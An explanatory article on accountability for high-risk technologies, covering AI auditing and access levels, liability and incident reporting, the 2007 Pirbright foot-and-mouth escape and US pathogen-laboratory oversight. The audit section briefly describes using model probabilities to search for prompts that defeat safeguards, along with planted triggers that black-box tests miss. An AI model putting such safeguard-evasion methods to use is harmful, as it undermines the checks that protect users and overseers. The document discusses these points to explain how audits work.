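# Accountability for high-risk technologies: who may audit, who is liable and who learns of incidents

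## The three questions and the terms they need

Accountability for high-risk technologies is the law, institutions and professional practice through which organisations answer to outsiders for the dangerous operations they run. A laboratory that keeps foot-and-mouth virus, an airline and a company that trains large AI models have little in common technically, but each can injure people who have no part in running it, and each knows far more about its own failures than outsiders do. Governments have tried to address these problems with rights of inspection, rules on who pays for damage, and duties to report accidents. Aviation has had such arrangements for decades, while most of those for AI developers are new or still proposals.

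The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to render a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, retells this story in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because the relation has since reversed, and citizens now expect those in authority to account to them.

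### An actor and a forum

Bovens thought that "accountability" had become so vague in modern use that it resembled a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defined it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

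This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a safety report in its own words, at a time of its choosing, does not have to report to any particular forum or answer questions about the report. Bovens therefore treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call it to account. A conscientious laboratory may have the virtue without being answerable to any forum.

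Scholars dispute whether punishment belongs in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks sanctions must be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because some effective forums cannot punish. An ombudsman often cannot fine an agency but still obtains redress for complainants, and an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. The looser wording suits high-risk technology, where the power to penalise someone for a fault often lies with a different body from the one that finds it.

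Bovens defined accountability with European public authorities in mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies his definition to machine learning and adds that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the test to AI itself and finds that too often people cannot question it or argue with it, let alone sanction it. That criticism of the tools may be fair, but a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the company that built or operated it is the actor that matters when harm occurs. Outsiders may struggle to work out who inside the company did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by treating the organisation as a single actor.

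The definition raises three practical questions. The first is who learns of incidents, because a forum cannot ask about an event it doesn't know about. The second is who may inspect, because the actor's account may be wrong or incomplete and someone else must be able to see the evidence. The third is who is liable, because an adverse judgement that has no consequences for the actor is hard to distinguish from an opinion.

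### Inspection, audit and evaluation

An inspection is an examination by a public authority that has a legal right of entry or access. An audit is an independent check of whether an organisation's claims are true and its practices adequate, measured against a stated standard. Auditors of AI companies mostly have no right of entry and depend on what the company agrees to in a contract. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

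Suppose a developer announces that it tests every model for hacking ability and holds back any that scores above a set level. An evaluation would measure one model's hacking ability. An auditor would check whether the developer tested every model, whether the tests were any good, and whether it held back any model that scored above the level.

The term "audit" is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations, which nearly merges the two terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing more broadly. In its definition, an outside party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. The broader definition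 is more useful for accountability because it includes risks that a good score on a model test does not cover. Brundage and colleagues point out that risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company governs itself, and that a model can do harm inside the company before any customer has used it.

"Frontier" also has two meanings. Brundage and colleagues define it by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. American state laws define it by computing power: a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that total. A company can estimate this figure before training, so it knows in advance whether the law applies. But a fixed number tracks capability only roughly,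 and a developer that finds a more efficient method may build a very capable model below the threshold.

How much an auditor can establish depends on their level of access. The categories in the table come from Casper and colleagues, who adapted most of them from software testing.

| Access level | What the outsider sees | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for queries the outsider writes | Ask for help with a cyberattack in a thousand different wordings and count the refusals |
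| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Use those probabilities to guide a search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), with freedom to modify it | Train the model a little further to find out whether a harmful ability lay dormant |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the company's own test results | Compare a published safety claim with the internal results behind it |

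*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues do not deny that such access is useful, but they list its limitations. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss rare failures and deliberately planted triggers. They cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

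White-box access, even with a complete copy of the model, does not give auditors the company's logs of what a system did last month, minutes of the meeting that approved its release, or interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more of this material when their conclusions need to carry more confidence, and propose a scale of AI assurance levels to express that level of confidence.

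### Liability and penalties

Under negligence, a party that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it. Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Product liability requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for harm caused by defective products, and many legal systems do not require proof of carelessness. A regulatory penalty is a fine or other sanction that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, even if nobody was harmed. A safe harbour protects a party from penalty or liability if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. Liability rules do not help a victim if the party that must pay has no money, which is one reason legislatures sometimes make insurance compulsory.

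The rules differ in the evidence they require. A negligence case depends on what the company knew and what it did about it, and most of the proof is in the company's own files. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, but must still show that the technology caused the injury.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or escaped the controls set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An escape that harms nobody fits both definitions, and official usage differs on how to classify such cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),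 reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A duty to report "incidents" may therefore cover near misses under the first definition but not the second. American state laws use another term, "critical safety incident", and each law defines it separately.

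The choice matters because near misses provide most of the information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate in their review is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody yet knows whether the ratios are similar for AI.

### Four audiences for a report

A regulator that receives an incident report can investigate, order changes and impose penalties. Reporting requirements can also influence companies that have had no incident. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. Reporting duties are less effective when they are vague. When American car-safety rules left it unclear which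 documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed. One of them later recalled cars for a fault it had denied.

Other operators can search their own systems for the same fault. To do so, they need a good account of its cause, but have little need to know who was to blame. They also need comparable reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers governments a form for this purpose with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

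Members of the public can buy from other companies or press politicians to act, and an injured person may learn from a published report what caused the injury. Courts can order compensation and compel a company to produce documents, and a report written for other readers may be used as evidence.

Using incident reports for learning conflicts with using them for accountability. People report most freely when the recipient cannot hurt them, and regulators and courts can. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from legal discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Companies settle claims confidentially out of the same fear, and some deliberately keep sparse records. Systems that serve both purposes are therefore rare, and Wei and Heim suggest that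 governments may need separate ones.

### Freedom of information

A report that only a regulator receives may still reach the public through freedom-of-information law, which lets people request government records. In the United States, any person has a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions and three exclusions, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*. The exemptions listed in the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *What are the categories of exemptions?* include classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, investigatory records compiled for law enforcement, and anything that another statute protects. A legislature that creates a reporting duty can therefore exempt the reports from disclosure.

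The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act permit agencies to withhold records but do not require it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). According to the Department of Commerce, an agency may release exempt material when it foresees no harm and no other law forbids the release. Agencies have little discretion over trade secrets, because a separate criminal statute bars federal employees from disclosing them without legal authority. The larger limit is that the Act covers only records that agencies hold, so people cannot use it to obtain a company's own files or to learn of an incident the company never reported.

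### A near miss at an invented company

Larkfield, an invented company, sells hospitals an AI agent that prepares drug orders. One night the agent writes an order for ten times the right dose. A pharmacist notices, cancels the order and calls Larkfield, whose engineers find that the agent misreads units when two patient-record systems fall out of sync. Nobody is harmed, so this is a near miss.

Larkfield's lawyer advises against reporting it. No law requires the company to report, and if a patient later died, a written report would give a negligence claimant the proof they need that Larkfield had known of the danger. The engineers write a patch and keep a two-line note. Neither the regulator nor competitors whose agents read the same record systems hear about the problem.

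In spring an auditor arrives whose contract gives her black-box access. She submits 5,000 test orders and the agent gets every one right, because her test set-up has only one record system, so there is no second system whose records could differ. She could have seen where to look from the log of that night, but she has no right to the logs and no reason to ask about that date. She truthfully reports that she found no dosing errors.

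In summer the patch fails at a second hospital and a patient dies. Her family ask the regulator for its records on Larkfield, but it has none. They can sue, and a court can order Larkfield to produce its documents, but Larkfield deletes its logs after 90 days, and a lawyer might not take the case on suspicion alone. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the dose came from the agent and not from a nurse or a faulty pump.

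If the legislature had barred courts from using near-miss reports as evidence, Larkfield might well have reported the near miss. The regulator could then have warned the second hospital, and the patient might have lived. If she had still died, the best evidence of what Larkfield knew would have been the report, which would be inadmissible. A narrower rule would protect the report but let the court use the logs, and a second rule would be needed to make Larkfield keep the logs.

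## The escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright in 2007

On 3 August 2007 British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in beef cattle near Guildford, in Surrey. The disease causes painful blisters on the mouths and feet of cattle, sheep and pigs. It rarely kills adult animals, but it spreads so quickly that governments slaughter affected herds and restrict the movement of livestock. The infected cattle were in a field about 4.5 km from Pirbright, the only site in the United Kingdom allowed to handle the live virus. The outbreak reached only eight premises, in Surrey and Berkshire, but the UK government acknowledged that its effects extended across Great Britain.

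*A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) reports early official estimates that the 2007 outbreak cost more than £100 million. The much larger epidemic of 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, cost about £8 billion.

### One strain and two operators

Within days, the government ordered two investigations, one led by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, and the other chaired by Brian Spratt, a professor at Imperial College London. Spratt's *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) identified the outbreak strain as O1 BFS 1860, which scientists did not believe was still circulating in nature. Laboratories at Pirbright had been using the strain in the fortnight when the cattle probably caught the disease.

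The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public research funder, owned the site. It leased the land to the Institute for Animal Health, a research body it sponsored, and the institute sublet part of it to Merial, a commercial vaccine maker. A small company called Stabilitech also worked with the virus in the institute's laboratories. The institute's researchers handled small amounts of the strain, while Merial grew 12,000 litres of it that July.

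An independent laboratory found that the genome of the outbreak virus differed at five positions from the virus Merial held at Pirbright and at six from the institute's. Foot-and-mouth virus picks up about one mutation each time it copies itself, so the one-position difference is weak evidence that the outbreak virus came from Merial, and Spratt would not say which operator was the source.

The quantities of virus made Merial the more likely source. Its site director told Spratt's panel that perhaps a tenth of the virus stayed in the cell debris after the company centrifuged each batch. Merial treated that debris with citric acid, but nobody had tested how well the acid worked on semi-solid waste. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus, about a billion infectious units would have entered the drains from that month's two batches. Half of cattle that each inhale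 12.5 units of this strain become infected.

### The drains

Waste from both operators ran through shared pipes to a treatment plant that the institute managed, where caustic soda was supposed to destroy any remaining virus. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which licensed the site, therefore counted the pipes as part of the containment system. Many of the pipes were clay, and the institute's engineers believed some were up to 50 years old. After the outbreak, investigators found cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey HSE publishes final report* (2007).

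All the parties must have known that the pipes were old, because Spratt found letters about replacing them that went back to 2003. The institute, Merial, Defra and the BBSRC had disagreed about the cost and the specification, and about how much of the pipe from Merial's building was Merial's responsibility. A plan to redevelop the whole site caused further delay.

Merial and the institute could each blame the other. The pipe from Merial's waste tank ran across the institute's land, and Merial paid the institute by the cubic metre to treat the waste it carried. Merial argued in August 2007 that it did not release water from the site, because it treated its waste and then passed it to the institute for further treatment. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but found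 that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat its waste.

Those two findings are compatible if the drains were part of containment. Merial's licence required it to make the virus harmless in any material leaving its laboratory, and waste still in the drains would not yet have left. Containment would then have depended on a sealed pipe, but no one had accepted responsibility for providing one. The institute's biological safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in its effluent. Callaghan, whose team visited the site that autumn, was "somewhat baffled" by the relationships there and recommended that one person or body be responsible for the biosecurity of a shared site.

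### The regulator as customer

Defra could inspect both operators under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 1998. It also paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright and depended on it to diagnose exotic animal diseases in an emergency. Defra's chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity.

Callaghan objected that Defra had a compelling interest in keeping the laboratory open, whatever problems arose with its licence, though he did not question the integrity of individual officials. The law made this conflict worse because Defra's only sanction was to withdraw the licence, which would have closed a laboratory it needed. Defra responded to its concerns about biosecurity at the institute by issuing licences for shorter periods than the usual five years. Local authorities were responsible for prosecution, but they had no role in inspection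 and little expertise in pathogens. Callaghan knew of no prosecution for breach of such a licence, although Surrey County Council was then considering one.

The correspondence about the drains best shows how the arrangement worked. In 2004 Merial asked Defra for its views on a plan to replace part of the system. A Defra official replied that it was "outwith my competence" to comment on the specification. That August Defra wrote to Merial that its treated waste might still be contaminated and needed containment until the final treatment, so Defra knew that the drains might carry live virus. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains were working and considered taking action.

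That conclusion is plausible, but the official's reply suggests ignorance as much as a conflict of interest, and a regulator with no stake in the laboratory could have been just as ignorant. One senior vet inspected all the highest-category laboratories alongside many other duties, and told Callaghan's team that inspectors had to learn on the job. Defra spent about £100,000 a year on inspection and licensing, whereas the HSE unit for human pathogens cost £1.5 million and had 15 specialist inspectors.

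Per facility, Defra's budget was closer to HSE's than the totals suggest. Defra had roughly £2,700 for each of the 37 licensed laboratories in England, and HSE had about £3,600 for each of the 425 or so facilities at the two highest containment levels on its list, though HSE's money also had to cover other sites. Training and full-time attention probably mattered more than money. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the government's handling of the outbreak, also blamed "weaknesses in the total regulatory system, not the failure of one individual", as quoted in the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*.

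Other inspectors visited Pirbright. HSE was responsible for staff safety, but because the virus endangers animals, not people, HSE did not regulate its containment. The Veterinary Medicines Directorate inspected Merial to check that its vaccines contained no live virus. Defra left vaccine production to the directorate and concentrated on Merial's waste, but the two agencies did not exchange reports, so neither could be sure that together they had covered everything. Defra had inspected the institute in December 2006 and found it satisfactory overall.

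Callaghan recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement by April 2008, and that a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens follow by the end of that year. HSE, acting as Defra's agent, later prosecuted the Pirbright Institute for breaches of its licence that had released no virus. The institute admitted the breaches, and a court fined it £22,000. Defra still issued the licence, but HSE, which did not depend on the laboratory, now enforced it.

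### Who learned, and when

Defra, the regulator, received several warnings before the outbreak. Two valve failures in 2006 released effluent that had not had its full 24 hours of treatment. The institute reported both, though it did not think they had created any risk of infection. In November 2006 it also told Defra that heavy rain in August had overloaded the treatment plant and stopped work in the restricted area. Defra learned of these near misses as it should have, but at the end of 2006 it reduced the institute's regular reports from four a year to two. Nearby farmers, who would suffer if the system failed, had no part in this correspondence.

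The public learned a great deal quickly. HSE published an initial report on 7 August, four days after officials confirmed the disease. It found a "strong probability" that the virus came from Pirbright, according to CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007). Defra published the final HSE and Spratt reports on 7 September and accepted all their recommendations, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007). HSE and Defra also sent a safety alert to other laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. Callaghan's review followed in December and Anderson's in March 2008.

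The September reports described a probable route but did not prove it. HSE judged it likely that live virus had leaked from the drains into the soil, and said that heavy rain in July might have increased the chance of a release. Lorries used in building the new laboratories then drove over the ground near the pipes. HSE established that some of them, "probably contaminated", left along a road that passes the first infected farm, and concluded that this was the likely link between the site and the farm.

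Spratt also thought a leak from the drains was the most likely cause, but was more cautious. Nobody had shown by experiment that there was infectious virus in the soil. Specialists in the disease thought cattle were unlikely to catch it from a vehicle that didn't enter the farm. The pipes had also probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so something unusual must have happened that July. The rain and the building work are plausible explanations, and their timing fits. Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

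Live virus escaped into the drains again in November 2007, this time from Merial's plant, but did not leave the site. Defra suspended the production licence. Hilary Benn, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the incident was contained but that he thought it right to report it because of public interest in the site, according to The Dairy Site's *Stakes Are Raised In Second Round Of FMD Leaks* (2007). The public therefore heard of this near miss within days, but Benn chose to disclose it after an embarrassing summer, and a less anxious minister might have kept quiet. Anderson, quoted in The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities*, thought the second leak showed that communication at Pirbright was still inadequate.

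### The farmers' claims

Fourteen livestock farmers, backed by the National Farmers' Union, sued the institute, Merial and the environment secretary in October 2008. They accused the two operators of letting the virus escape and the minister of failing to license or regulate the site properly, as New Law Journal's *Foot and mouth claim* (2008) reported. Seven of the farmers had animals culled because of actual or suspected infection. The other seven had no animals culled but lost money because of restrictions on moving livestock.

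The first group recovered everything they claimed. A later ruling on legal costs, Tugendhat (2009), in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, sets out the terms. In August 2008 the institute and Merial offered to pay these farmers' damages as if they had won, but the farmers' solicitors refused to settle without an admission of liability. The defendants' solicitors replied that none of their clients would admit liability, since each believed that "if there is any liability it attaches to one of the other Defendants". In February 2009, on the last working day before the hearing, the farmers settled without an admission and accepted a confidentiality clause that was not in the earlier offer.

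Full payment was a good result for the farmers, particularly as no scientist could say which laboratory the virus came from. The operators had offered to pay jointly, so the farmers did not have to prove which one it was. But because of the settlement, no court examined the dispute about the drains or decided who was at fault.

On 31 March 2009 the judge dismissed the other seven claims without a trial. BBC News' *Foot-and-mouth cash demand fails* (2009) reported that these farmers' land was in Surrey, Kent, Yorkshire, Cumbria and Wales. The institute, Merial and Defra then asked the court to order payments towards their legal costs of £250,000, £510,000 and £60,000 respectively.

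### Why foreseeable loss was not enough

A person who sues for negligence in English law must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless and caused them a loss. The leading case on escaped animal viruses, *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, concerned an earlier outbreak in the same part of Surrey. Auctioneers who sold cattle at the Guildford and Farnham markets sued because the outbreak had damaged their business. The High Court decided the case in 1965, and the law reports published it in 1966.

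The auctioneers argued that the research institute should have foreseen their loss and had failed to take proper precautions. The court held that this was not enough. *Cases on Negligent Statements (Negligence and Strict Liability)* (2017) summarises the rule that a duty arising from a risk of direct injury is owed only to people who could foreseeably suffer that injury to their person or property. The virus could injure cattle, but the auctioneers had no cattle of their own at risk. Their loss was purely economic because it did not result from injury to them or damage to their property.

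*Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 Court of Appeal case, is a simple example. Contractors negligently cut the power to a steelworks. The judgment, reproduced on judy.legal, lists £368 for damage to the metal in the furnace, £400 for the profit lost on that metal and £1,767 for four more melts that the works could not carry out. The court allowed the £368, and also the £400 because that loss followed from the damage to the metal. It refused the £1,767, although the same negligence had caused that loss and it was just as foreseeable.

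The virus never reached the animals owned by the farmers in *Pride*, although owning animals it could infect appeared to give them a stronger case than the auctioneers. Mondaq's *Environmental torts and pure economic loss* explained that the farmers lost money because the government restricted movement across England and the European Union banned imports of animals, and that they could show no tangible physical damage. The judge held that the operators owed them no duty to prevent losses of this kind.

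The farmers also claimed in private nuisance, which protects the use of land, and under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century rule that makes an occupier strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from its land, but these claims failed too. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) described the judgment as limiting liability for losses caused by government measures after an environmental disaster, whichever of the three grounds the claimant uses. Strict liability therefore did not widen the kinds of loss for which the farmers could claim.

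The courts' main reason for the limit is that liability would otherwise have no obvious end. The judge in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* observed that in a farming community an escape of this virus "can foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area". In 2007 the affected area was much larger. If a sheep farmer in Cumbria could recover the cost of a movement ban, a haulier with no sheep to carry, an abattoir or a village pub that lost its market-day trade could make much the same argument. Mondaq (2009) noted that the decision would reassure liability insurers, who cannot easily price a risk of unknown size.

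The objection to the rule is that it leaves innocent people to pay for someone else's failure. FarmingUK's *United Kingdom-Landmark court decision* criticised the judge for putting policy ahead of the merits and justice of the case. The line between the two groups of farmers is hard to defend as fair. On 9 August officials slaughtered the animals on a farm next to the first outbreak because they suspected disease, which laboratory tests did not confirm. A farmer in that position was among those the operators offered to pay in full, while a neighbour who could not sell healthy lambs had no claim.

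Narrow liability may also weaken the incentive to prevent leaks. The operators had spent four years disagreeing about the cost of new pipes. If a leak would cost the country more than £100 million but they would have to compensate only the owners of culled animals, they had less reason to settle the dispute than the danger warranted. Compulsory insurance for pathogen research would not correct this by itself, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. A legislature could make some economic losses recoverable up to a fixed limit, which would address the courts' fear of unlimited claims, but it would have to decide which businesses were close enough to the harm to qualify.

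## American oversight of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The United States has no single regulator for laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Whether federal rules apply to a laboratory depends on what it holds and who funds it. Any laboratory that holds a pathogen or toxin on the select agent list must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever owns it. An institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow NIH's biosafety rules for certain kinds of work. Many universities are subject to both sets of rules, and some companies are subject to neither.

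### Registration and inspection

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program. Its list includes the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, as well as the toxin ricin, so a laboratory like Pirbright would have to register if it were in the United States. To register, a laboratory must describe its work and name the agents it will hold, the people who will have access and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access.

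At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents, according to its tenth annual report. The FBI's checks had identified 18 applicants whom the law bars from access. Registration can be slow, and in 2024 the program approved one application that it had received in 2019.

Inspectors may arrive unannounced. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, so at least 34 of the 230 organisations were not inspected that year. Some inspections covered the whole facility for a renewal, while others covered only a new room or the riskiest parts of the work.

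The American program has more options than Defra had at Pirbright. It can agree on a corrective plan with a laboratory, suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it. It can also refer a case to investigators, who may seek a fine. The program's legal basis, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, set maximum fines of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, since adjusted for inflation.

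The program used few of these powers in 2024. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, started one corrective plan and referred one organisation to investigators over its inventory records. It cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. The numbers could also be low because inspectors prefer persuasion to punishment, and the annual report does not list the deficiencies they found.

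The federal government also runs many of the laboratories that it regulates. Federal bodies were 13% of registered organisations, but five of the eight approved for biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. The conflict of interest that Callaghan saw in Defra could therefore arise here too, although the program can refer serious cases to inspectors general, who are independent of the staff who run the laboratories.

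### What counts as a release

Laboratories must report every theft, loss or release of a select agent immediately. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release.

The program defines a release as any event that exposes someone at work to an agent or lets an agent past the primary barriers of containment, even if the agent never leaves the building. Examples include a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal, and a spill outside the ventilated cabinet in which staff handle samples. None of the 273 releases caused illness or spread an agent to the surrounding community.

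Most of the reports, 190 in all, came from unregistered laboratories, which the program does not inspect. For example, a hospital technician may work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn only later that it contained *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lasting fever. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 were at unregistered laboratories.

Registered laboratories sent the other 83 reports. The annual report names none of these laboratories, so readers can't tell whether ten releases happened in ten laboratories or all in the same one. Neighbours and scientists choosing where to work therefore can't use it to judge how safe a particular laboratory is.

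In one of the nine losses, the laboratory later recovered the missing agent. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

The program also states that since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. This statement is reassuring about catastrophic accidents but does not cover workers who fell ill and recovered.

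In July 2026, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* still listed the 2024 report, released in September 2025, as the newest. The Federal Select Agent Program has published figures for 2025 on how quickly it issues inspection reports. It issued 164 final reports in an average of 19 business days, and 88% met its target of 30 business days. Prompt reports help laboratories correct faults sooner, but these figures do not show what faults inspectors found.

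### What the law keeps from the public

A freedom-of-information request will not reveal which laboratories the totals include. The 2002 Act bars the responsible federal agencies from releasing registration and transfer records that would identify a laboratory or the agents it holds. The bar also covers notifications of theft, loss or release. Agencies must withhold the identifying parts of an inspection report if they determine that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. Congress can still obtain the information.

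Legislators passed the Act after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. The case for some secrecy is strong, because a database that matched pathogens to addresses could help a thief. The bar on disclosing incident notifications is harder to justify, because it covers descriptions of accidents, such as needlesticks, as well as the locations of freezers. Scientists who work with select agents often publish papers that name the agent and their university, so concealing the same facts in an accident report adds little security.

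The bar applies to federal agencies and does not stop a laboratory from publishing its own account, but without a duty to publish, a laboratory has little reason to do so.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from a sample from Dugway. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had sent live spores to almost 200 laboratories and contractors in the United States and abroad over more than a decade. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax, though some people who might have been exposed took antibiotics.

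Dugway was a registered laboratory subject to inspection, and the program has to approve each transfer of a select agent in advance. But the program's regulations did not apply to dead spores, so once Dugway had decided that a batch was dead, it could send the spores out without approval. The recipients' safety depended on Dugway's own test for surviving spores.

Such a test can easily miss live spores, because staff try to grow bacteria from only a small part of each batch, and a few survivors in a large batch may not be in that part. If ten live spores remain and the test uses a twentieth of the batch, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. A Defense Department review in July 2015 found that the scientific literature gave laboratories too little guidance on how to kill the spores reliably or test for survivors.

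An inspector could have found Dugway's locks, training and inventory all in order. More frequent inspections of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the fault lay in a scientific assumption that nobody had tested well enough. Merial's acid treatment at Pirbright had the same weakness. Mandatory reporting also failed, because Dugway could not report a release it did not know about. A recipient discovered the error by repeating the test.

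The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that nobody knew how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens completely, partly because the Federal Select Agent Program's reporting form had no question about it. The program tightened its regulations in 2017, and laboratories must now validate their methods for killing select agents and keep a certificate for the material they treat.

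### NIH's committees and incident reports

The second regime, the NIH Guidelines, began nearly 50 years ago with rules for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The Guidelines now also cover synthetic genetic material. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding.

The institution does much of the checking itself. It must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee to review the experiments that the Guidelines cover. At least two of the committee's members must have no other tie to the institution, but the institution appoints them all.

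Under the current rules, described in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an institution has 30 days to report a significant accident, illness or violation to NIH. It must immediately report a definite exposure at biosafety level 2, or even a possible exposure at level 3 or 4. The levels run from 1 for the least dangerous work to 4 for the most.

Anyone may request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIH warns institutions that it may release them in full. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, published a first batch of 1,184 pages. In one report, the Mayo Clinic described an incident on 10 February 2020 in research the clinic funded itself. No one reported it to the clinic's biosafety office until 26 March, 45 days later. A 30-day deadline is of limited use if laboratory staff don't report incidents promptly. The public learned of this one about two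 years after it happened.

Committee minutes are easier to find than incident reports. Institutions must post on their websites the minutes of all meetings held since 1 June 2025, and must supply older ones on request, according to NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026). The minutes should summarise the proposed research and the committee's assessment of its risks. A reader must still obtain the incident report to compare what the committee expected with what later went wrong.

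### The draft of August 2026

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines with a broader policy. The policy, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the rules from genetically engineered material to biohazards in general, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. It would apply to all biohazard research at any institution that receives any NIH money, whoever funds the project.

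The largest change for the public concerns incident reports. According to the NIH table of changes (2026), the current and proposed rules differ as follows for three kinds of event.

| Event | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Possible exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4 | Immediate report to NIH, public on request | Report to NIH, posted online |
| Definite exposure at level 2 that needs only first aid | Immediate report to NIH, public on request | Report within the institution, posted online |
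| Research without the committee approval it needs | Report to NIH within 30 days, public on request | Report to NIH, posted online |

NIH would be told less about minor accidents at level 2 than it is now, though the public could read more about them. This is a sensible use of NIH's time if outsiders read the reports. If they don't, a series of small accidents with the same cause could go unnoticed by anyone with the power to act.

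NIH (2026) also drafted the form that institutions would have to use. They would provide a timeline, the training and protective equipment of those involved, the root cause and the corrective actions, in lay language as far as possible. One box is for a failure to inactivate or decontaminate material, such as the one at Dugway. Institutions would have to name the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the research, but identify everyone else only by job title, and they must not identify the building or room.

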